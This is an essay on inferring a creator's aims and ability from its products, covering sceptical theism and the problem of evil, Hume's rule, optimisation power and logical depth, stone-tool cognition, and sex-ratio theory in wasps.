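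Rowe thought it unlikely that God's reasons for allowing suffering would be beyond us. He agreed that God would know of goods that we don't, but said it doesn't follow that the goods that justify our suffering are among them. Those goods would probably involve the people who suffered, who should then be able to recognise them when they came. A believer can reply that they will come only in an afterlife, but the existence of a perfect maker doesn't imply this, so it is an extra assumption that needs its own support. Wykstra thought theism already implied that God's reasons would be hidden. He and Bruce Russell noted that many workings of the physical universe are hard to discover, and suggested that the moral purposes of a world made by God might be too.

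Rowe also used the comparison with parents to support his own case. Loving parents may send a sick child to hospital without being able to explain why, but they visit, offer comfort and make sure the child knows they love it. Many people have suffered horribly without any sense of God's presence. "Unlike the good parents, God has been on holiday for centuries," Rowe wrote. This is a good answer, because the qualities that make us trust parents also lead us to expect comfort from them. Rowe admitted that it doesn't refute sceptical theism, since some good we can't imagine might depend on God's silence.

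### Bergmann's theses

Rowe had also generalised from the goods we know of, arguing that since none of them would justify the fawn's suffering, probably no good would. Similarly, a gardener whose hot peppers never flower in early spring might conclude that no hot pepper does. Her conclusion may be reasonable if she has grown many varieties, but not if she has grown only habaneros.

In 2001, Michael Bergmann argued that we can't tell whether our sample of goods is any better than a garden full of habaneros. He proposed that we have no good reason to think any of the following:

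1. The possible goods we know of are representative of the possible goods there are.
2. The possible evils we know of are representative of the possible evils there are.
3. The connections we know of between goods and the permitting of evils are representative of all such connections.

The third thesis concerns logical connections, in which a good could not exist unless someone permitted a certain evil. Bergmann claims only that we have no good reason to think our samples are representative, not that they are unrepresentative. The goods we know of aren't a random sample, and nobody has a list of all possible goods to compare them with. Rowe conceded that objections of this kind had "somewhat diminished" his confidence in the inference.

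The theses are plausible, but they apply to reasons against permitting suffering as well as to reasons for permitting it. The fawn's agony might be necessary for some good, or lead to some evil, that we can't conceive of. If we regarded these possibilities as equally likely, they would roughly cancel out, and the reasons we can see would still favour preventing the suffering. A sceptical theist can answer that ignorance doesn't justify treating them as equally likely. But ignorance also doesn't justify expecting the unseen reasons to favour permitting the suffering.

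### Philo's four makers

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humean Arguments from Evil against Theism* lists four kinds of maker that Hume's Philo compared: supremely good, supremely malicious, partly good and partly malicious, and neither good nor malicious. Philo noted that much suffering seems unnecessary. For example, pleasure seems able to motivate animals as well as pain does.

He rejected a purely good or purely malicious maker because the world contains both good and ill, and he rejected a struggle between good and evil powers because the laws of nature are uniform and steady. That left a maker with "no more regard to good above ill than to heat above cold".

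Kraay (2003), in *Philo's Argument for Divine Amorality Reconsidered*, doubts that Philo meant this argument seriously. Earlier in the dialogue, Philo refuses to infer the shipbuilder's skill from the ship and says we have too little experience to support any theory of the world's origin. Kraay thinks Philo is parodying Cleanthes by showing that Cleanthes' methods can also support a completely different conclusion about God.

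The argument has gaps, whatever Hume intended. Kraay cites Keith Yandell's objection that the list is incomplete because it omits possibilities such as two makers who are both mainly good. Dale Jacquette asks why a conflict between good and evil should show up in the laws of nature and not in human souls, where we do find one. We would also expect a mixture of good and ill from a single maker with mixed motives. To favour indifference over mixed motives, Philo would need to consider which creatures suffer and when, not just that some do.

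### Draper's comparison of likelihoods

Paul Draper's 1989 argument uses that further detail. He asked whether theism or a *hypothesis of indifference* better predicts the pattern of pleasure and pain that we observe. The hypothesis of indifference is roughly that life on earth does not result from the actions of a benevolent or malevolent creator.

We know that pleasure encourages useful behaviour, such as eating, and that pain discourages harmful behaviour, such as touching fire. If nobody cares how creatures feel, we would expect pleasure and pain to keep serving survival and reproduction, regardless of who suffers. If the maker is good, we have some reason to expect them to serve moral purposes too, for instance by giving virtuous people more pleasure and vicious people more pain. Draper argued that what we observe fits indifference much better.

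The fawn illustrates this. Pain normally helps an animal escape a fire, but the pain of a fatal burn continues for days after it has stopped being useful. As with Yudkowsky's starving elephants, natural selection would not favour switching the pain off, but a kind maker would have had a reason to.

In *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA*, Draper grants that if we wouldn't expect to know God's reasons for certain evils, our inability to explain those evils is not strong evidence against God. But the evils themselves are separate evidence, so Draper doesn't need to claim that he would be able to see God's reasons. Similarly, someone who can't see fleas on a dog has learned little about whether the dog has them, but a rash on the dog may still be evidence that it does.

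Sceptical theists have two main replies. Peter van Inwagen suggests that, for all we know, a pattern of pleasure and pain like ours is necessary for the great goods of having higher animals in a world with regular laws. If so, a good maker would have had to accept it. Perrine argues that if theism is true, Bergmann's theses probably are too, and that together they prevent us from predicting how much pleasure and pain there would be.

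If Perrine is right, we do not know how likely a good maker would be to produce what we see. Sober said the same about design in general. If so, Draper could not count the pattern against God, and a believer could not count the world's beauty or happiness as evidence for God.

### The evil-god challenge

In 2010, Stephen Law asked believers to consider a maker who is all-powerful, all-knowing and completely malicious. Most people find this absurd because the world contains too much love, laughter and beauty. But a defender of the evil god could reply that these goods make worse evils possible, and that such a god might give us children so that we can grieve for them and free will so that we can choose to be cruel.

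Where those explanations were not enough, the defender could appeal to Bergmann's theses, which include no claim about the maker's character. If we have no good reason to think that the evils we know of are representative, we can't rule out an evil so great that a malicious maker would permit every good in the world to bring it about. Anyone who rejects the evil god because of the good in the world relies on the kind of inference that sceptical theists forbid.

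A believer can answer that there are other reasons to think the maker is good. Some philosophers argue, for example, that a being who understood everything would understand what is good and want it. But that argument does not rely on observing the world, so a believer who uses it is no longer inferring the maker's aims from the product.

In *Skeptical Demonism*, Wes Morriston tests the hypothesis of a perfectly good maker alongside that of a perfectly malicious one. He argues that if the hypothesis of indifference would lead us to expect the observed mixture of good and ill more than either of these would, we have a reason not to accept either. We can accept this argument without believing that the maker is indifferent, or having any opinion about the maker at all. Morriston's conclusion is more cautious than Philo's, and the objection that Philo's list is incomplete does not defeat it.

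### Whether we could trust the maker's word

If we can't infer the maker's aims from the world, the maker could perhaps tell us what they are. But goods we can't see could justify deceiving us as easily as they could justify allowing suffering. A sceptical theist, for example, can't infer that God has no reason to deceive us about the age of the earth just because we can't think of one.

Bergmann replies that we can know ordinary facts without first ruling out deception. On some theories of knowledge, people know what they see as long as their eyes are working properly, even if they can't prove that nobody is deceiving them. Kenneth Boyce explores the related idea that we are entitled to trust our senses until we have evidence against them. These replies seem reasonable for the age of the earth, since we can study rocks without relying on anything God has told us.

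They help much less with claims we could know only from the maker. Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that sceptical theists can't know anything for which God's word is the only evidence. The promise of eternal life is the usual example. A promise supports what it promises only if the maker would be more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. If goods we can't see might justify lying, we can't say how much more likely that is.

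Rowe made a similar point without supposing that God lies. He wrote that, for all we know, redeeming Satan and the other fallen angels would be a greater good than giving human beings eternal life, and God can't do both. A sceptical theist can't dismiss this by saying it seems unlikely.

One possible reply is that lying is wrong whatever good it might do, so a perfect being would never lie. If this rule applies to makers as well as people, no unseen good could justify a lie by the maker. But we would first need to know that the maker is good, and we can't take its word for that, because a malicious maker could say the same. A record of true statements wouldn't prove it either, since a maker planning one important lie would have good reason to be truthful beforehand.

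Critics also ask why sceptical theists should prevent suffering if any suffering might serve an unseen good. Defenders have a better answer to this objection. A mother may let her son risk a bad mark by not forcing him to do his homework, because the freedom to fail teaches him responsibility. The good comes from her permission and not from the bad mark, so his teacher has no reason to want him to fail. Likewise, a good that depends on God not interfering gives people no reason to let others suffer.

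### Superior makers other than God

Wykstra's condition applies to any maker. If an observer sees no reason for a feature of a product, this is evidence that there was none only to the extent that the observer would probably have noticed one. The more the maker's knowledge exceeds the observer's, the less likely the observer is to notice a reason. The 53-toothed gears of the Antikythera mechanism looked pointless to people who knew only about its eclipse dial, even though both they and the maker were human.

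Greater power has the opposite effect. The more options a maker has, the less often it has to accept an unwanted feature to get a wanted one. A maker with vast knowledge but limited power could have let the fawn suffer simply because it couldn't prevent it. How much we can learn from a puzzling feature therefore depends on whether the maker has more knowledge or more power. The debate about God is an extreme case because God is supposed to have unlimited amounts of both.

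The condition gives us no reason to trust a superior maker. In *Collins' Case for Cosmic Design* (2008), an essay for the website Internet Infidels, Draper makes Sober's point that we can't predict anything in particular from the bare idea of a designer. He adds that supposing the designer is good gives us expectations but also a greater risk of being wrong. Someone who describes the maker as good and then explains away every failed prediction with unseen reasons takes that risk without gaining any expectations.

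We can still learn from experience what such a maker's products do. Suppose explorers find an alien machine that has burned everyone who has touched it. The builders may have had an excellent reason that no human could understand, and the explorers' failure to think of one doesn't rule this out. But the explorers have no grounds for assuming that the reason was kind. The past burns are also very good evidence that the machine will burn the next person who touches it.

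## How much ability a product proves

A product shows that its maker could produce at least that much, but it rarely shows the limit of the maker's ability. The explorers with the alien machine can't tell what its builders wanted, but they know the builders could make a machine that burns people. The builders may also have been able to make far more impressive things, and this one may have been a toy to them.

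### Hume's rule

Hume argued in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that if we know a cause only by its effect, we should not credit it with any qualities "beyond what are precisely requisite to produce the effect". He was arguing against people who inferred a perfect god from an imperfect world.

Beaudoin, in *On Some Criticisms of Hume's Principle of Proportioning Cause to Effect*, imagines that all we know about a grown man called Joseph is that he lifted a magazine off the floor. We may still assume that he could lift much more, because we know how strong men usually are. If we knew nothing about human strength, his lifting the magazine would give us no reason to credit him with more strength than that took, or to deny that he had more.

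Beaudoin amends the rule to allow for what we know about effects of the same kind. One foot is enough to leave a footprint in the sand, but we infer a creature with two, because two-footed people normally leave such prints. Hume accepted that inference, so the amendment only makes his meaning explicit.

We can sometimes also infer an upper limit on a maker's ability from its product. If an unknown object exactly balances a one-kilogram weight, it weighs exactly one kilogram. If a god always had to do its best, as Leibniz thought, the world would show exactly how much that god could do. Both inferences depend on knowledge that does not come from the product, namely how balances work and how hard the maker was trying. If the Antikythera mechanism really did jam within months, that suggests its maker couldn't cut gears accurately enough, but only because we are confident that the maker wanted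 the pointers to keep moving.

Swinburne objected that Hume's rule would end science. Suppose the earth's gravity accelerates an asteroid three miles wide. Read strictly, the rule lets us credit the earth only with the power to accelerate that asteroid on that day, which explains and predicts nothing. Beaudoin replies that we may credit a cause with whatever we need to explain all its known effects adequately. We have seen the earth attract objects of many different masses, so we can predict that it would attract a heavier asteroid than any so far. But we have no comparable record of a god making worlds of varying difficulty. Every agent we have observed has limits, and someone who can lift twenty kilograms may be unable to lift two hundred.

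Swinburne also argued that unlimited power is a simpler hypothesis than power with some particular limit, since a limit needs explaining. Beaudoin sees little reason to think that positing infinite quantities makes a hypothesis more likely to be true, and points out that physicists usually try to remove them from their theories. Even if Swinburne were right, the case for unlimited power would rest on a general preference for simple hypotheses, and the product would be evidence only that its creator had enough power to make it.

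To apply the rule, an observer has to know what it took to produce the effect. Hume compared our judgement of the world to an illiterate peasant's judgement of the *Aeneid*. The peasant might suppose that anyone with writing materials could have composed it, and so greatly underestimate the minimum ability required. A measure of difficulty that did not depend on the observer's impressions would help.

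### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed one such measure in *Optimization* (2008). List everything that could have happened, rank the outcomes by how well they serve the maker's aim, and find what fraction of them rank at least as high as the actual outcome. Then:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(1 / fraction of outcomes ranked at least as high)

Suppose a lock has ten switches, each of which can be up or down, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings opens it. Someone who wanted the lock open and got it open has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If four settings would open it, the fraction that work is 1 in 256, and opening it takes 8 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome corresponds to about 20 bits.

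Nobody can calculate the figure for a real car, but it must be very large. If we assembled the parts of the air conditioner at random, we would almost always get a car with no working air conditioner. A car can score highly without being the best possible one, as long as better cars are a tiny fraction of all the possible arrangements of the parts.

The figure also depends on what would have happened without the maker. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposed measures, therefore includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. If nine of the ten switches were rusted in the right position, opening the lock would count as only one bit.

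A high score means that chance would rarely do as well, but we also need to know how likely an optimiser would be to produce the same outcome, as Keynes's point about long odds showed. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave an example. If we knew that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

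A more serious difficulty is that we can't rank the outcomes until we know the aim. Suppose 30 coin tosses give a random-looking sequence of heads and tails. If the aim was to get exactly that sequence, the result is the best of about a billion possibilities and scores 30 bits, but if the aim was to avoid it, the result is the worst and scores zero. Every outcome ranks first under some aim, so we can make any product look like the work of a very capable maker by choosing the aim to suit it. The economist Robin Hanson commented that we could explain any behaviour as optimising some preferences, but added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

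Yudkowsky argues that an observer who uses some of the evidence to infer a maker's aim and ability must then be able to predict at least as much of the remaining evidence from those two beliefs. Specifying a random-looking sequence of 30 coin tosses takes 30 bits, so the claim that somebody wanted that sequence takes as many bits to specify as it explains. If the next 30 tosses repeated the sequence exactly, the claim would explain more bits than it takes to specify.

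Even when a process reliably reaches the same result, we might be able to explain it without giving it an aim. If a coin always lands heads, we can describe that pattern without saying that the coin wants to land heads. Talk of aims is most useful when we can predict the result but not the steps. For example, someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue could much more easily predict that it would win than predict its moves. But an observer who has only a finished product usually cannot disturb the process to see whether it still reaches the same result.

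We can sometimes judge a creator's ability without knowing its final aim. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with flexible cables that carry huge currents without resistance at high temperatures. We could rank cables by how well they carry current, and conclude that the makers were very able, without knowing what they used the electricity for. But we would need to know enough physics to see how hard such a cable is to make. Yudkowsky also warns that a mind with better knowledge than ours may choose plans that look mediocre to us, so we underestimate its power. The main sign of this would be plans that keep turning out better than we expected.

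### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure that doesn't require an aim. *Complexity in the Universe* defines an object's *logical depth* as roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. Bennett treats that description as the most plausible explanation of the object because it requires the fewest arbitrary assumptions. The number of steps is then the length of the object's most plausible history.

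| Object | Shortest known description | Time to run | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | "Print 0 a million times" | Short | Shallow |
| A million coin tosses | The list of results | Short | Shallow |
| The second million digits of π | "Calculate π, skip the first million digits, print the next million" | Long | Possibly deep |

Very orderly and very random objects are both shallow, which fits the intuition that neither takes much work to make. The digits of π are only "possibly" deep because nobody has ruled out an equally short program that produces them faster.

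Other programs may be almost as short as the shortest one but run much faster, so the exact definition has to account for them. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits. Anyone who claims that the object arose in fewer steps must therefore accept *s* bits of arbitrary assumptions. If *s* is 20, that is like accepting a one-in-a-million coincidence.

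A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. An old rock may be shallow even if its isotopes record its great age, because a computer could quickly simulate its history if little happened to it. Even a worthless object can be deep, and so set a high minimum for its maker's ability. Bennett once found the pull-tab of a beer can outside a hotel and judged it nearly as deep as the civilisation that had made the beer, since it is hard to see how a pull-tab could exist without a civilisation. When asked how it compared with the Alhambra, he said that the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much".

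Bennett proved that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. But a fast process can easily copy a deep object. A single bacterium dropped into a bottle of nutrients soon fills it with descendants, and the full bottle is hardly deeper than the first bacterium. So depth is evidence that the slow work happened at some point, but whoever made the object may not have done it. As with Hume's dull shipbuilder, the minimum ability a product proves is that of the whole process behind it, and may be far above the ability of the person who built it.

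Logical depth is a mathematical example of a property for which we can prove a lower limit, but not an upper one, from the object alone. According to Bennett, we can prove with exponential effort that a deep object is deep, but we cannot prove that a shallow object is shallow. A string of digits that looks random might be the output of a short but extremely slow program that nobody has thought of. As with Joseph and the magazine, knowing what produced the object usually lets us set an upper limit, in this case by showing how quickly a computer could simulate that cause.

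### Cleverness and time

Neither measure shows whether a maker was clever or merely had a lot of time. Suppose one person opens the ten-switch lock by trying one setting a minute, which could take 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. Another studies the mechanism and works out the setting in one minute. Both leave the same open lock and score 10 bits.

The score doesn't determine the number of attempts either. If the lock clicked whenever a switch moved into the right position, someone who didn't understand it could open it by testing each switch once. Natural selection has a similar advantage over pure chance because it keeps small improvements as they arise, so it could produce a rabbit, although shaking a box of atoms never would. Unlike the correct switch positions, each improvement has to be useful at the time, and none is a step towards a goal chosen in advance.

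Logical depth counts steps, regardless of how fast the maker takes them. A result that takes a trillion steps is equally deep whether the maker finishes in about 17 minutes, at a billion steps a second, or in about 32,000 years, at one step a second.

Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. On this measure he calls evolution "stupid by human standards" because it needed millions of species and an immense amount of time, even though human engineers can't yet build a butterfly. This seems a reasonable way to compare makers, but it requires knowing what resources they used, which for evolution we know from fossils, geology and genetics. An observer who had only one butterfly, and didn't know how long its maker had taken, could tell that a great deal of work had gone into it, but not whether a genius had made it in an afternoon or a mindless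 process had taken a billion years.

### Telling evolved organisms from engineered ones

Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, asks whether we could at least tell those two makers apart. He imagines leaving fifty evolved organisms and fifty engineered ones on another planet for alien scientists to sort. The aliens know that each organism is equally likely to be evolved or engineered, but they know nothing about life on Earth and have no fossils or other related specimens. He argues that the problem cannot be solved in general if the possible makers have unlimited computing resources and equal prior probabilities.

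His argument treats each organism as a string of bits. An engineer could in principle write a program that produces any computable pattern, including a perfect imitation of evolution. Evolution with unlimited resources could also eventually produce any such pattern, so no string rules out either an engineer or evolution as its source. The usual clues don't settle the matter, because each has two explanations. Similar DNA in two species may indicate common descent, or an engineer who reused old code. A blind spot may come from a process without foresight or from an incompetent designer. Useless features, such as the wings of flightless birds, may be left over from evolution, but engineered products also keep obsolete parts, such as the ashtrays in aeroplanes.

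This result is weaker than "unsolvable" suggests. Even if both makers could produce a given organism, one may be far more likely to do so, and with equal priors that one is the more probable maker. Yampolskiy himself concludes that we can have probabilistic estimates but never certainty. The organism gives no evidence about which maker produced it only if the engineer imitates evolution so well that both would produce the same organisms equally often.

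Yampolskiy's conditions also exclude much of the evidence that a real investigator would use. If time is limited, a complex organism on a very young planet is unlikely to have evolved there. If one kind of maker is much more common in the area, an investigator can treat it as the more likely source from the start. Yampolskiy says that anyone who could watch the maker at work could be certain of the product's origin. Some engineers also sign their work, and geneticists have written messages into DNA that range from "E=MC2" to entire books. Random mutation would eventually produce these messages, but only with unlimited time. In practice, researchers can even try to trace engineered DNA to a particular laboratory.

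Yampolskiy would also accept as evidence a part that evolution could not reach because every path to it passes through less fit forms. But he allows that such parts may not exist. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs and can vary in so many ways that there may nearly always be an unnoticed path that avoids those forms.

Yampolskiy suggests that we can often estimate the minimum intelligence needed to make an artefact. Someone below that level would fail, though not everyone above it would succeed. This estimate works only after we have ruled out makers with no intelligence at all. He cites a jumping insect whose legs have interlocking gears, which seem to call for an engineer but evolved without one.

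### Stone tools and their makers' minds

Archaeologists who study stone tools usually know that somebody made them, so they can ask what kind of mind it took. In *From Things to Thinking*, Currie and Killin call this a *minimal-capacity inference*. The archaeologist identifies what anyone would have needed to make an object and infers that its makers had it.

One example is a flute from Hohle Fels in Germany, about 40,000 years old. Its maker scraped a vulture's wing bone smooth, reshaped one end as a mouthpiece and pierced five finger holes. Cut marks suggest that somebody measured where to put the holes. People don't develop such instruments all at once, so there was probably an established tradition of making them. The flute suggests planning and good memory, which are unsurprising in humans of that date.

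How much ability hand-axes prove is more controversial. These teardrop-shaped tools belong to the Acheulean industry, which began about 1.7 million years ago. Gary Tomlinson argues that their makers had minds much like those of great apes. He thinks they copied one another's sequences of movements, and that the axes' symmetry came from the way hands and stones interact, without anyone planning it. Killin argues that making one took forward planning, at least a rough mental image of the finished tool, and sustained attention, since a careless blow can put a splinter of stone in the eye. At Isampur Quarry in India, the makers struck flakes from slabs of about 65 kilograms, which seems to have taken two people. They also carried tools or raw stone up to 13 kilometres, and later up to 100. These distances are strong evidence of planning, but measuring them requires knowing where the stone was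 found and where it came from, so an axe with no known location can't provide this evidence.

Any claim about the ability a tool required can fail if someone finds an easier way to make it. Moore and Perston (2016), in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, looked for easier ways by preventing Moore, an experienced stoneworker, from planning ahead. Before each blow, he identified every place on the stone from which he could strike a flake, and a random number generator chose one. He then removed the largest flake he could from that spot, and repeated this until the stone was too small. He worked through 29 large cobbles and 30 medium-sized flakes, which gave 1,115 successive shapes to examine.

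The results included shapes resembling hand-axes, and stones that looked prepared in advance to produce a particular flake. Archaeologists had taken both as signs of advanced thinking. Moore and Perston suggest that researchers missed the simpler possibility, that such stones could be made without planning, because modern stoneworkers find it hard not to plan ahead. When they copy an ancient tool by planning it, they conclude that its maker must have planned it too.

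The experiment lowers the minimum ability needed to explain some tools, but not all. Moore still chose the angle and force of each blow with a modern expert's skill, and the randomly made shapes were only "handaxe-like". He and Perston accept that exceptionally complex tools require a plan. Stout, Hecht and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, provide some evidence for planning in Acheulean toolmaking. They taught people ancient methods and scanned their brains while they judged possible next steps on half-finished tools. People who judged strategy well were better at making Acheulean tools, but not the simpler, earlier Oldowan tools. This shows that strategy helps modern people, who may be working in a more demanding way than the original toolmakers did.

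Bennett's mathematics requires the same thing. To prove that an object is deep, we must show that no equally simple cause could have produced it faster, and archaeologists have no complete list of causes to check. Currie and Killin think that weak theories about how objects and minds are connected limit their field more than a shortage of objects does.

In *What Can the Lithic Record Tell Us*, Pain distinguishes minimal-capacity inferences from *cognitive-transition inferences*, which treat an advance in technology as evidence of an advance in minds. These are riskier because they assume that the earlier makers could not have produced the better tools, whereas the tools show only that the later makers could. The earlier makers may have had the ability but no need for such tools, or they may have lived in groups too small to develop and pass on the technique.

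Neanderthals show why it is risky to treat a creator's known products as the limit of its ability. Stibbard-Hawkes's *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* notes that researchers have recently come to recognise more of a shared humanity in Neanderthal minds. It also reconsiders what objects reveal by looking at how living hunter-gatherers use materials. This is a useful check because we can find out how these people think without relying on their tools. Much of anyone's most sophisticated thinking may go into things that leave no remains, such as a story, a song or a plan for a hunt.

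## Whether the aim of natural selection can be read from organisms

Archaeologists must infer what Neanderthals thought from little more than tools and bones, but biologists can watch natural selection in living populations and calculate what it should produce. Biologists can therefore check whether someone who looked only at organisms would correctly identify natural selection's criterion, which is the nearest thing it has to an aim. The proportion of males among an animal's young is an especially good trait to check, because different criteria predict different proportions.

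### Boys and girls in London

John Arbuthnot's *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710) contains a table of the boys and girls christened in London in each of the 82 years from 1629. Boys outnumbered girls every year. If a surplus of girls had been just as likely, the chance of this would have been about one in five trillion trillion. Arbuthnot concluded "that it is Art, not Chance, that governs". He reasoned that men die more often than women because they face danger in seeking food, so God sends extra boys to ensure that every man can find a wife of suitable age and the species never dies out.

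The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli objected that chance need not mean even odds. If each birth had 18 chances in 35 of being a boy, and London had 14,000 births a year, the odds would be 300 to 1 that a year's proportion of boys would fall within the range in the table. Abraham de Moivre defended Arbuthnot, saying that anyone who found dice with 18 white faces and 17 black ones would conclude that somebody had made them that way for a purpose.

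In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober points out that Bernoulli described the mechanism that produces boys and girls, while de Moivre asked where the mechanism came from. Sober also objects that Arbuthnot had no independent reason to think God wanted equal numbers of men and women at the age of marriage. A God who did want this could have stopped so many young men from dying.

Still, Arbuthnot's explanation fitted the table, and in 1710 nobody had a better one. Biologists recognized his mistake only when they found another criterion that predicts the same surplus of boys but makes different predictions about other animals.

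### Why equal numbers are stable

Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that natural selection would even out the numbers of males and females in species that pair off. If there were too many males, some would find no mate, so parents who had fewer sons would have more grandchildren. He withdrew the argument three years later and said it was "safer to leave its solution to the future".

In 1884, Carl Düsing showed mathematically that the argument holds without monogamy. Every animal has one father and one mother. Suppose 100 males and 300 females together have 1,200 young. The average male has 12 and the average female has 4, so a mother of ten can expect 120 grandchildren if all ten are sons but only 40 if all are daughters. Genes that lead mothers to have sons will spread, and males will become more common. Once there are 200 of each sex, sons and daughters both average six young, and no mother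 gains by having more of either. This holds even if a few males father most of the young, because the calculation uses only the average.

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher added the cost of raising young in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Suppose a population raises *m* sons and *f* daughters, which cost their parents *c*ₘ and *c*_f each and will together have *N* young. Selection stops favouring either sex when sons and daughters bring parents the same number of grandchildren for the same effort:

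N / (m × cₘ) = N / (f × c_f), so m × cₘ = f × c_f

Under Fisher's principle, parents as a whole invest equally in the two sexes. If a son takes twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, there will be half as many sons. The principle can also account for the surplus of boys in London. More boys than girls die while their parents are still caring for them, so the average boy born takes up slightly less of his parents' effort.

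If natural selection favoured whatever made populations grow fastest, there would usually be far fewer males. Suppose each mother raises ten young and one male can fertilise nine females. The population grows fivefold each generation if the sexes are equal in number, but ninefold if every mother has one son and nine daughters. If God wanted every male to have a mate, as Arbuthnot thought, he would make the sexes equal in species that pair off, but would make far fewer males in species where one male takes many mates.

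Evidence from bark beetles can distinguish these possibilities, whereas a record of human births could not, however long. Hamilton (1967) described species in which a male cuts a chamber in a tree and mates with up to eight females there. Yet the sexes are equal in number, and many males seem to die without attracting a mate. This is wasteful for the population and contrary to what Arbuthnot would have expected, but it is what happens if selection favours parents with more grandchildren.

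### Wasps that mate where they hatch

Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton, a British biologist, considered parasitic wasps whose males do not. A mother lays her eggs on a host, such as a fly pupa. Her offspring mate with one another when they emerge, and then only the mated females leave to find new hosts. If she is the only mother on that host, her sons compete with one another for their own sisters, so she gains nothing by having more sons than it takes to fertilise all her daughters.

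If *n* unrelated mothers share a host, a son can also mate with other mothers' daughters. Suppose that every mother has the same number of young, that one of them makes a proportion *x* of hers male, and that the rest make a proportion *y* male. Her success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise. Per egg, this is:

success = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)y)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

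The first term is the number of her daughters. The first bracket is her sons' share of all the males on the host, and the second is the total number of females they compete for.

We want the proportion at which no mother can do better by being different from the others. At that point, a tiny change in *x* away from *y* has no effect on her success:

−1 − 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − y)/(ny) = 0

Each extra son replaces one of the mother's daughters, which gives the −1. Her sons also lose the 1/*n* share of matings they would have had with that daughter. The last term is the mother's gain from her sons' larger share of all the matings. Solving for *y* gives (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is 1/4 for two mothers, 0.45 for ten, and close to Fisher's 1/2 for very many. For one mother it is zero, meaning that she has only as many sons as are needed to mate with her daughters.

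The predicted sex ratio needs a correction for wasps, because their males develop from unfertilised eggs. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which favours an even higher proportion of daughters. Hamilton's computer simulation put the stable proportion of males for two mothers between 0.205 and 0.215. *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (Taylor and Bulmer, 1980) derived the exact formula, which gives 0.214.

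Wasps that breed inside figs are a good comparison because the number of mothers per fig varies. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical figures.

| Mothers in the fig | Proportion male, simple formula | Corrected for wasp inheritance | Typically observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough | Just enough | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
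| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Many | Close to 0.5 | Close to 0.5 | About 0.5 |

This is a remarkable fit for a calculation that starts from little more than the number of mothers. It is not exact, partly because mothers differ in how many eggs they lay and populations differ in how inbred they are. According to the review of fig wasps, some of the other examples biologists cite for the theory are unconvincing.

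The results for *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that attacks fly pupae, fit the theory less well. In experiments by H. G. Wylie, 20 per cent of the eggs laid by undisturbed females were male. The figure rose to 59 per cent when the hosts already contained another wasp's eggs and had other females walking over them. Hamilton admitted that his formulas for hosts sometimes shared by two mothers cannot give more than 25 per cent, and said only that the change was in the right direction. Later, in *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to identify the offspring of wild females, and found that the females' behaviour agreed with some extended versions of the theory but not others.

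*Sclerodermus harmandi* fits Hamilton's theory much worse. Several females of this species may raise their young together on one host. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* describes 110 groups, whose broods averaged only 3.2 per cent male. Groups with several mothers had far fewer males than the theory predicts. Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, showed mathematically that cooperation between related females can favour a lower proportion of males. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, think that explanations based on cooperation correctly predict fewer males, but not how few. They propose that some mothers produce most of the sons and suppress the sons of others.

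Biologists can test the assumption that some mothers suppress other mothers' sons by observing the mothers, although adding an assumption after each failed prediction may look like what Sober accuses defenders of design of doing.

### Groups, individuals and genes

The wasps also help show what selection favours. Hamilton used the measure of success above to compare two mothers who share a host.

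| Proportion of sons | Success if the other mother has 1/4 sons | Success if the other mother has 1/2 sons |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

A mother with 1/4 sons does better than one with 1/2 sons would in her place, whoever her companion is. If mothers meet at random, genes for 1/4 will therefore spread. Yet when the two types share a host, the mother with 1/2 sons wins by 1.33 to 1.17, so selection doesn't favour beating one's neighbour. Nor does it favour the most productive group, since two mothers with the minimum of sons would together score 4, while two with 1/4 sons score 3. Hamilton noted with pleasure that this stable result is halfway between the group's best and the combined score of 2 in a war of all against all.

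We can describe this outcome in two ways. One is that each mother avoids making her sons compete with their brothers. The other is that the outcome is a compromise, because groups with fewer males produce more wasps, but within a mixed group the mothers with more sons do better. Sober favours the second description, and Hamilton recognised it too. Both descriptions use the same calculation and so predict the same proportions, which means we can't choose between them by counting wasps.

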